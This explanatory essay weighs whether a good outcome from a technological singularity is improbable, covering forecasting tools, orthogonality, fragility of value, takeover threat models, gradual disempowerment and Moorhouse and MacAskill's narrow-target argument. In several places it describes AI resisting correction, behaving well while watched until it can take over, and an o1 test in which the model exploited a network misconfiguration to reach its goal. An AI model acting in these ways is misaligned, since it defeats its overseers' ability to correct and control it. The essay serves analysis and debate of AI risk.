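# Is a good outcome from the technological singularity improbable? The arguments and the base-rate objections

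## The terms of the debate and the argument in outline

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) passes human ability and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Writers who take the idea seriously disagree about how it would turn out. Some think most of the ways it could go are bad for humanity, so a good outcome is improbable unless something selects for it. Others reply that bad outcomes can outnumber good ones without being more probable, that humanity's record with earlier upheavals is more encouraging, or that nobody understands the process well enough to estimate the probability.

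In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the singularity in terms of prediction, as the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set aside a loose sense (rapid technological change with unpredictable results) and a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity), and used the word for Good's explosion. Such an explosion would produce superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

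AI already does part of the research that goes into new AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates its agents, working unaided, finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, though the mix of tasks also changed. The same article reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of that company's AI research and development in August, and that the evaluator METR measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated in September.

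Whether all this ends in a singularity is a separate question. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Michael Nielsen multiplied the probabilities that human-level AI arrives within 100 years, that it then rapidly improves itself, and that the result transforms the world. He concluded that reasonable people could put the probability of a singularity anywhere from 0.2% to just over 70%. Some philosophers, such as David Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), doubt that it will happen at all. The debate over outcomes concerns a conditional probability, the chance that things go well given that a singularity happens, so someone who thinks a singularity is very unlikely can still think it would be a disaster.

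### Three thresholds for a good outcome

A "good outcome" can mean that people survive, that they survive and keep control of their future, or that the future is mostly great. The researchers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill define a mostly great future as one with at least half the value of the best achievable future.

Suppose that fifty years after the singularity ten billion people are alive, healthy and well fed, but AI systems run the courts, the armies and the economy, and no vote or protest can change what they do. This outcome is good if the test is human survival, but not if it is human control. Vinge had something similar in mind when he wrote that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and invited readers to think of the different ways humans treat animals.

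In another version of the story, people do keep control. They abolish disease and poverty and live comfortably on Earth, but never do anything with the rest of the universe within their reach. If the best achievable future is worth 100 units and their future is worth 5, their future falls far short of mostly great, although most people alive today might be delighted to live in it.

A future could be mostly great with no humans in it, so the thresholds don't form a single ranking with a mostly-great future at the top. Chalmers raises this possibility when he writes that replacing all humans with nonhuman systems would plausibly be bad from the standpoint of human self-interest, but that there is a case that it would be objectively good, at least for someone who thinks the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. A probability of "a good outcome" therefore means little unless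 its author specifies the threshold.

The same problem affects p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Some futures with billions of people fit the second half of that definition, so two people who both give a p(doom) of 20% may fear different outcomes.

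### Base rates, priors and other tools of forecasting

A probability is easiest to understand over many forecasts. If a reliable forecaster gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.6, about 60 of them should occur. Benedikt Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, and statisticians generally call this property calibration. Nobody can check a single forecast of the singularity this way, because it would happen only once, so much of the argument is about how forecasters arrive at their probabilities.

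One way to estimate a probability is to look at past cases. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, and the set is the reference class. Höltgen discusses the example of the actor Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Those women are the reference class, and the share of them who developed the disease is the base rate. But Jolie also belonged to the class of all women, for whom the rate is far lower, and different doctors may sort the same patient into different categories. The reference class problem is that one event belongs to many classes, which give different probabilities. Doctors have plenty of records to help them choose a class. It is much less clear whether the singularity belongs with past inventions or, as Vinge suggested, with the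 rise of humankind among the other animals.

A forecaster can take the outside view, which relies on the record of similar cases, or the inside view, which relies on the details and causes of the case itself. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives the example of a team estimating how long it will take to design an academic curriculum. The team can study its own plan and members, or it can find out how long earlier teams took to design similar curricula. Forecasters disagree about how useful the outside view is when the new case has causes that no earlier case had.

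When there are no records, people sometimes use the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally probable if there is no reason to favor one over another. If a friend hides a coin in one of two closed fists, the probability is one half for each fist.

Höltgen points out that more than ignorance justifies giving each face of an eight-sided die a chance of 1/8, or each face of a twenty-sided die a chance of 1/20. Manufacturers make dice so that each face should come up equally often, and long experience shows that players cannot in practice predict a throw any better. Nobody has designed possible futures to be equally likely, and there is no record of repeated trials to show that they are. Equal shares also depend on how one divides up the possibilities, which is the difficulty behind Bertrand's paradox.

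A prior is the probability given to a claim before a particular piece of evidence is considered. An office worker in a windowless room, in a town where it rains on one day in ten, has a prior of 10% for rain. Then a colleague who carries an umbrella on 60% of rainy days and 20% of dry days walks in with one. The umbrella is three times as probable if it is raining as if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is three. A likelihood ratio measures how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true as if its rival is.

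Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that the umbrella should make. It is simplest in odds, where a 10% chance becomes odds of 1 to 9. Writing $H$ for the hypothesis (rain) and $E$ for the evidence (the umbrella):

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The new odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Here the prior odds of rain are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so the new odds are 3 to 9, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 9) = 25%. Counting days gives the same answer. Out of 100 days, 10 are wet, with an umbrella on 6 of them, and 90 are dry, with an umbrella on 18, so it is raining on 6 of the 24 umbrella days.

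The same reasoning that applied to rain applies to the claim that the singularity will go well. A person who starts at 10%, and then learns something three times as probable if things will go well as if they will not, should move to 25%. A person who starts at one in 1,000 should move to about 0.3% on the same evidence. Thorstad interprets the maxim about extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence to mean that a claim with a low prior needs strong evidence to become credible. So two people can agree completely about what a new experiment shows and still disagree widely about whether the singularity will go well, because they started with very different priors.

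### The core argument

The case for pessimism, in outline, goes like this:

1. The possible outcomes of a singularity are very varied.
2. Few of those outcomes are good for people.
3. Nothing known selects strongly for those few.
4. So a good outcome is improbable.

Much of the support for premise 2 comes from the idea that indifference, without malice, is enough to do the damage. Good predicted that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers gives the example of an AI that values scientific progress and is neutral on human existence. It has no wish to hurt anyone, but he does not expect humans to survive it in the long run. Such an AI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers or users did not want it to have.

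How plausible premise 2 is depends on the threshold for a good outcome. Every future in which people survive and keep control is also one in which they survive, so the argument is at least as strong against control as against survival. Someone could accept that few possible futures are mostly great but deny that people survive in only a few.

The argument depends on premise 3 more than its place in the list suggests. Almost every way of putting together the parts of a car produces something that will not drive, yet almost every car that leaves a factory does drive, because engineers and inspectors pick out the rare arrangements that work. The rarity of working arrangements would be a reason to expect failure only if someone were assembling the parts at random.

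Some critics accept that good outcomes are few but object to the step from premise 2 to the conclusion. That step is a counting argument, an inference from "there are many more possible Xs than Ys" to "an X is more likely". Turning a count into a probability requires a rule for weighting the possibilities. The principle of indifference, which weights them equally, is such a rule, but these critics see no justification for applying it to possible futures or possible AI goals. They don't need to name anything that favours good outcomes, because they claim only that the pessimist hasn't shown such outcomes to be improbable.

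Critics of premise 3 point out that developers choose what to build and reward the behaviour they want. Chalmers grants that rewarding certain actions gives people some control over the values of a system that learns, but he warns that good values in an early system may not persist in the more powerful systems it creates. A philosophical version of the objection draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If greater intelligence brings greater rationality, a superintelligence might turn out benevolent whatever its makers did. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously but leans towards David Hume's view that a system can have any values, however intelligent it is.

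Supporters of the reassuring kind of base-rate objection point to dangerous changes that humanity has come through before. If people came through them by noticing and correcting mistakes, the same habit may select for good outcomes again. The pessimist has to argue that the habit will fail this time, perhaps because the first serious mistake will leave nobody able to correct it.

Other critics object to giving any number. Nielsen, writing about whether a singularity will happen, observes that anyone who gives a very high or very low probability is implicitly claiming to understand a good deal about why it will or will not happen. The same applies to how a singularity would turn out. "Improbable" is already a rough number, and someone who thinks that nobody knows the mechanisms, or that no reference class is close enough to be useful, has no grounds for calling a good outcome either improbable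 or probable.

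## The case that few possible AI goals leave room for people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that even without a record of past singularities, people understand enough about superintelligence to call a good outcome improbable. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for two decades, and Soares is its president. They reason that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, that almost any goal leaves out something people care about, and that a superintelligence with such a goal would use up what people need to live.

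### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. In the chess program Stockfish, for example, one part searches through possible moves and another scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reversed the scores, the program would use the same search to find ways to lose.

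Supporters of the thesis expect a similar split in a superintelligence, which is Hume's view of values applied to machines. Better knowledge of the world would help it predict the results of its actions, but would not determine which results it prefers.

To replace its goal with a better one, an AI would need some standard by which the new goal was better. This is a problem for the common reply that a truly intelligent machine would notice that its goal was pointless and replace it. Yudkowsky's stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand that people find this absurd, but it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result, and an AI that no longer cared about paperclips would make fewer. For the same reason, it would resist its makers' attempts to correct it.

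The orthogonality thesis only concerns what is possible. A brilliant AI could have excellent or terrible goals, so the pessimist still has to explain why terrible ones are more likely.

### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky gave part of the explanation in *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay on the site Read the Sequences. He argued that what people value has many parts, and that losing a single part can take away nearly all the worth of a future. Suppose an AI had every human value except the dislike of repetition. It would work out the best possible experience and then replay it until the end of time. Hardly anyone would want that future, even if each replay contained friendship, beauty and good jokes.

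Yudkowsky gives two more cases. An AI that valued pleasant feelings, but not the things those feelings are about, would fill the future with minds that felt they had fallen in love or made a great discovery when they had done neither. An AI that valued discovery but not experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he isn't quite sure this is possible. In each case one missing value ruins the outcome, just as a single zero makes the product of ten numbers zero. He thinks several different omissions would be this serious, but not all of them.

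Yudkowsky disputes the idea that any intelligent being would get bored because trying new things is useful. He argues that it is useful only up to a point. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with different, unknown payout rates should try several, then stay with the best one for the rest of the night once it is clear which that is. He expects most goal-seeking machines to explore in this limited way and then settle down. People go on wanting novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of how humans evolved.

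Yudkowsky would welcome a future that doesn't look human, even a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks such a galaxy would come about only if something that valued it was working to create it.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the boredom story itself is plausible. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that engineers who could give an AI every good value except a love of novelty could almost surely stop it from acting before they had finished. They also accept that nobody would have to list human values one by one. In principle, engineers could give an AI the goal of doing what people mean and let it work out the details, though they consider this a pipe dream with current methods.

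The researcher Katja Grace has a different doubt, which is that an AI might learn her values more accurately than she could write them down. Someone listing human values might leave out boredom, just as someone describing a face might forget the nose. But image generators learn faces from examples, and they draw them much better than Grace can. She adds that people's values already differ a little, and that she would quite plausibly like a future someone else chose, so a future shaped by slightly wrong values need not be worthless.

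One answer to Grace is that drawing an ordinary face is an easy test. An AI asked to draw the most face-like face possible may produce something grotesque. A superintelligence with the power to reshape the world would also be looking for an extreme, so small errors in its understanding of human values could matter a great deal.

Even if value is very fragile, that is mainly a reason to doubt that the future will be mostly great. A world that repeated its best day forever could still have billions of living people in it. To argue that a slightly wrong goal would lead to human extinction, the pessimist also needs a reason why the AI would not leave people alone.

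### Competition for resources

Grace illustrates the usual reason with a party. Alice wants as many cupcakes as possible, and Bob wants really good music. A party can have both, but if they have only $200 to spend, every dollar that goes to the band is a dollar less for cupcakes.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as power and survival, are useful for most final goals. Researchers have proved versions of it for idealised agents. If the claim is right, AI systems with very different goals would all compete with people for the same things. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2025) describes three ways this could kill everyone. A superintelligence could use the air, water, sunlight and food that people depend on as raw material. It could remove people because they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it could wipe them out by accident, as its factories multiplied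 and their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. Rapid copying needs little time to reach an enormous scale. One tonne of machinery that doubled in mass every day would outweigh the Earth after 73 days, although it would run out of material long before that.

Soares makes a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could destroy life on Earth without touching the planet. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. The abundance of energy elsewhere would not protect the Earth, because the AI could harvest energy here as well as there.

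Many goals do not require a star's worth of energy. Grace, for example, wanted a green card and never considered taking over the world to get one. She thinks that if she were smarter and more strategic, she would just find a more efficient way to get one.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies to the objection that an AI might be content with few resources. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and he doubts that an easygoing AI could do that. An AI with a hundred separate wants would keep seeking energy if a little more always helped satisfy just one of them. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working servant to save itself effort.

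He gives an early example of machine persistence from a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model had to break into some software and retrieve hidden text, but the software had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found another way in through a configuration mistake, started a new copy of the software and retrieved the text. This persistence was impressive, but pursuing an assigned task is very different from wanting the Sun.

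### The easy prediction in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares use these ideas to make a prediction about any superintelligence built with methods like today's. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers start with billions of random numbers and run an automatic process that adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are good, rather than designing the AI part by part. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant.

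Training rewards behaviour, and many different internal drives could produce the same good behaviour, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar and not a desire for nutrition. Proponents of this argument think that only a vanishingly narrow set of drives would stay in line with human flourishing in all circumstances, so training is very unlikely to hit on one. The AI would then pursue whatever drives it did have, and people would suffer as orangutans do when loggers clear a forest because people want the land, though hardly anyone wishes orangutans harm.

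MIRI defends the premise that nothing known selects strongly for good outcomes by arguing that developers do select, but for the wrong thing. Teaching a tiger not to bite does not make it care about its trainer's life. Testing has a similar weakness. Watching how someone uses power in a board game reveals little about what they would do with real power, especially if they know they are being watched. A superintelligence that could not yet take over would have every reason to behave well.

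Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't say when or how the disaster would happen, which they call "hard calls", but they consider the outcome an "easy call". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their comparisons. It is easy to predict that a particular person who buys a lottery ticket will not win, even though nobody knows which numbers will come up. Everyone knows that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can work out where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. Yudkowsky and Soares also give the example of a chess spectator who can't guess any of Stockfish's moves but can still be confident that it will beat a human.

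MIRI uses the lottery to answer people who say that good and bad outcomes are equally likely because nobody knows what a superintelligence would do. It argues that most of the tickets humanity could draw are losing ones. The comparison assumes that each ticket is about equally likely to be drawn, which critics of counting arguments reject. The prediction about Stockfish has firmer support, because chess programs have a long record of beating people. It supports the claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict, but not the claim that a conflict would occur.

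To illustrate who would win a conflict between AI and humanity, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people do, getting through about two hundred years of thought each week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find designs that need few tests. Its research leaders put the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

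### Losing control without a takeover

The book describes a conflict between people and a powerful AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without such a conflict, even if no AI ever sought power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, falling revenue and soldiers who refuse to fire.

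AI could remove each of these needs through steps that need not look disastrous to the people taking them. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its competitors have to follow. As wages shrink, people's spending has less influence on what the economy produces, and the government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies. Oil states are a partial precedent because a government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to care what its citizens think. If machines also do the policing, strikes and protests pose little threat. People who lose influence in one area then find it harder to resist losing it in another, because companies with most of the wealth can lobby for laws that suit them.

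People could slow this process by owning the AI companies, taxing them, or using AI advisers to defend their interests. But these protections depend on laws, and the people relying on them would have less and less to bargain with. The argument therefore supports a loss of human control more strongly than it supports human extinction. People without influence might live for a long time on generous pensions, as long as nobody with influence wanted to cut them.

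The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a related danger in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. He imagined a society in which machines do almost all the important thinking and want something quite different from what people want. An employer can cope with one bad employee, but he compared this situation to having ten for every human being. He thought people might find arrangements that kept the machines in check, but his best guess was that the machines would get what they wanted.

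Grace tries to put numbers on this sort of world. She treats thinking as a resource, like petrol, and expects AI to produce so much of it that human thinking becomes a small part of the total. Her question is how much of the new supply would work towards bad futures and how much towards good ones. Some AI systems would be agents, with goals of their own, and others would be tools. In symbols, let $a$ be the share of the new thinking that agents do, $s$ the share of their thinking that they can devote to their own goals, $c$ the share of the tools' thinking that agents manage to capture, and $b$ the share of agents' goals that are bad. The share working towards bad futures is then:

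$$b\,\big(a s + (1-a)c\big)$$

Grace guesses 50% for $s$, because agents have to spend time on the jobs people built them for, and 20% for $c$. If agents do half of the thinking and half of their goals are bad, the result is 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.10), or 17.5%. Even a share this small could matter, because most human effort goes into everyday purposes, and the share that works towards a good long-term future may be smaller still.

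The most uncertain number is $b$. Grace rejects the counting argument that $b$ is probably high because there are so many possible goals. She takes more seriously the worry that companies will find it profitable to build AI with bad goals, since other people would bear most of the harm.

### Would an AI spare people because it costs so little?

Even an AI that controlled the solar system might let people live, because they need so little of it. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance. With $R$ for the Earth's radius and $d$ for its distance from the Sun, both in metres:

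$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.37\times 10^{6})^2}{4\,(1.496\times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare that light to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would say no to most people who asked. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI that cared nothing for people would likewise have no reason to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere. If it did care, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

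People might not be able to secure their sunlight by trading with AIs. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, each country ends up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't show that trading is better than taking the other country's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and many were slaughtered.

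Christiano's objection is harder to answer because it relies on neither trade nor complete indifference. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth livable would also slow its expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year. Even a faint preference about people would outweigh such small gains. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more on preserving the environment, on the gods of other cultures and on the proper treatment of fictional characters.

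Christiano also argues that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has seen, spend well over a millionth of their resources on the interests of weaker creatures. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers reward them for being kind to people. He sees no good reason to be confident that these systems will end up a million times less kind than humans.

Soares answered that his post was about an indifferent AI, and that whether an AI would care slightly was a separate question. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care about something rather like humans, but he expects such an AI to replace humans with an improved version, which he does not count as survival.

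The supplement to the book develops this reply. An AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that worms count as people and build a paradise for them. Conservationists are fond of nature, but many would remove malaria mosquitoes and agonising parasites if they could, and an AI that was fond of humans might similarly want to change some things about them.

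These examples show that slight concern could go wrong in many ways, but not how often it would. The claim that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target again relies on counting possibilities, whereas Christiano uses evidence from humans to try to find out what minds are actually like. His evidence is limited to one species, and it also shows that people often care about animals without giving them the lives the animals would choose.

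Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, and took Soares to be defending something like 99%. Another commenter gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, so a takeover would have a one-in-three chance of causing extinction. The commenter later lowered the estimate.

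Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason people would die. An AI that ruled the solar system alone would lose almost nothing by delaying a few days to spare people, but an AI fighting a rival might lose the war by delaying, and people would be in the way. Soares expects the first superintelligence to win too quickly for a long struggle over resources. An AI could also be impatient. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, but notes that a very slight concern for people would not be enough if the AI felt that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it wanted.

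Soares allows that humanity might get something, such as a spare asteroid or a place in an alien zoo. He hasn't thought much about which outcome it would be, because he cares far more about what happens to the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people want to know above all whether they and their families will be killed.

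## The case that most futures people survive still fall far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that even if people survive and no AI ever turns against anyone, the future could still lose most of the value it might have had. They wrote the essay for Forethought, the research organisation where they both work.

They consider all the futures humanity could reach if it survives, and weight each one by how likely it would be if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. They then ask what fraction of the total weight belongs to mostly great futures. This fraction is not the probability of a good outcome, because the weights leave out the effect of any such effort.

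On their scale, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile, so only one future in 10,000 would be better. The threshold for a mostly great future is 0.5, and the threshold for a near-best future, or "eutopia", is 0.9. They define the values using gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.1 if having it for certain is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

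MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion is harder to accept than it first sounds. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to live almost as they like, on an unspoiled Earth with no war and very little animal suffering. In their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), they admit that they intuitively strongly prefer this world to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best one and a 90% chance of extinction, but they think this intuition is wrong.

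### How a single mistake could lose most of the value

One reason is that terrible moral mistakes can be hard to notice. For most of history people lived in societies with slavery or the subjugation of women, and many saw nothing wrong with it. On most moral views, something comparable is happening today. An opponent of abortion sees over 70 million wrongful deaths a year, and someone who cares about animals sees tens of billions of them living in misery on farms.

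Wealth and freedom might not prevent such mistakes. A rich society could own digital minds the way people own software today, and treat them far worse than it should. Or it could give them full voting rights, and they could soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. A society could also waste most of its resources by being wrong about what matters, for example by devoting them to friendship and art when only pleasure matters, or to blissful machines when friendship and knowledge matter too.

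The size of the population raises the same difficulty. If the value of a world is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, a small and very happy population could miss almost all the value that was possible. But on some rival theories, a huge population with lower wellbeing would be the mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't take a side, but argue that on many of these questions no choice is safe on every reasonable view, and that the people who chose wrongly might be perfectly content.

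### Value as a product

Yudkowsky's argument about the fragility of value, that one missing ingredient can ruin a future, has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as the treatment of digital minds, the size of the population and the variety of lives, each scored between 0 and 1:

$$V = x_1 \times x_2 \times \cdots \times x_N$$

A future that scores 0.7 on each of five factors is worth 0.7⁵, or about 17% of the maximum. A future would need to score about 0.87 on every factor to be worth half the maximum. One that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth would be worth 10%.

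Moorhouse and MacAskill also model the scores as random, drawing each factor's score independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average score is a half, but with $N$ factors the average value of the future is $2^{-N}$, or about 3% for five factors. With five factors, a future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures in the model are worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

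Much of this pessimism comes from assuming that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be better at deciding how many people there should be. If all five factors always had the same score, the average value would be one sixth, about five times as high, even though no single factor had improved. In a comment on the summary, Moorhouse makes the general point that correlation between the factors can greatly raise the expected value of the future.

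The number of factors matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) gives the example of ten factors at 0.9, which multiply to about 35%. A hundred factors at 0.9 would leave less than 0.003%. The model shows how a future could be good in most respects and still fall far short, but we can't use it to work out how likely that is.

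### Which theories of value make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value "fussy" if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely without deliberate effort (they suggest below 1%), and "easygoing" if it implies that such futures are fairly likely.

The clearest fussy theories are linear in resources, so twice as many galaxies put to the same use are worth twice as much. They are also unbounded, meaning that value has no upper limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the available value. Reaching all the galaxies would not be enough if, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, the best use of matter and energy is many times better than nearly all the others. A civilisation would also have to find that use and devote most of its resources to it.

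A bounded theory, which sets a ceiling on value, is also linear in practice if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, so it is no easier to satisfy. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total, and diminishing returns are negligible over so small a range. Similarly, a billionaire gets less from a second billion pounds than from the first, but gets almost exactly as much from the next ten pounds as from the ten after that.

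For the remaining theories, which put a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how they combine good things with bad. Let $g$ be the amount of good, $b$ the amount of bad, and $v$ a function that levels off towards 1 for large amounts of good and towards −1 for large amounts of bad. A theory can value good and bad separately, as $v(g) + v(-b)$, or jointly, as $v(g - b)$.

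Suppose one star system of happy people is enough to bring $v$ to 0.5, and a civilisation spreads across 10²² stars, with happy people around all of them except one, where people suffer just as intensely. If we value the good and the bad separately, the happiness is worth almost 1 and the suffering −0.5, so the total is just under 0.5 and the future is not mostly great. If we value them jointly, the one bad system hardly changes the total, and the future is worth almost 1.

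Joint valuation is thus the main easygoing option, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this theory, a future with a million galaxies of suffering, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, is no better than extinction, but adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would make the whole mostly great. Such theories may also make human extinction preferable, since a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one. The commenter OscarD proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump, but thought it would probably still make extinction preferable.

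MacAskill has since proposed a theory, in *The Saturation View*, in which each near-copy of an existing life adds less value than the one before. Under this theory, filling the universe with copies of a single blissful being would be a poor use of it.

Someone unsure which theory is right could average them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, an unbounded theory values common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and two bounded ones value it at 0.8. With equal confidence in each, the average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. They object that this method treats the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future as the same under every theory. In the 1920s astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. That discovery would have cut the unbounded theory's influence on any choice with fixed stakes more than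 a billionfold under this method, which seems absurd. The methods they prefer give the unbounded theory more influence, though they call such comparisons between theories "very thorny". Their case for a narrow target is weakest here, because it depends on how much weight to give theories that many people find extreme.

### Aiming at a narrow target

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a narrow target need not be an improbable one. They point out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight. Natural selection also produced wings more than once, without a designer. Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask what might steer people towards a mostly great future.

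People already agree about a good deal, and attitudes to slavery and women's rights have improved, but this is limited evidence that nearly everyone with power will come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about ultimate goals. Those disagreements may matter little now but much more later, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. Past progress also relied on mistreated people speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and developers could design digital minds never to complain.

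Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. Great wealth might make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, their wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so they give away about 6% of that income. Some people might also keep wanting more for themselves without limit, even collecting galaxies.

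Their main argument against convergence applies whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people refuse to act on it, or prefer not to find out. If there aren't, people who start from different values have little reason to converge. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best.

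OscarD was more hopeful in a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), suggesting that even if most people never look for moral truth, the few who do could slowly influence everyone else. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better views are also more persuasive, and that bad ideas may spread more easily.

### Trade and threats

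Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a minority who hold the right view and bargain with everyone else. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this "moral trade", an exchange between people with different moral views that leaves each of them thinking the world is better. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie giving up littering.

Far larger bargains may be possible after a singularity. People who want a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, and those who want as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even if one was much smaller. AI could also help find good bargains and make contracts that nobody can break.

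Trade works less well between groups that each want as many galaxies as possible for their own purpose, since every galaxy one group gains is lost to the other. Both could still benefit if the same resources served both purposes. For example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could support a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But if each group's ideal is very specific, a compromise may be worth little to either.

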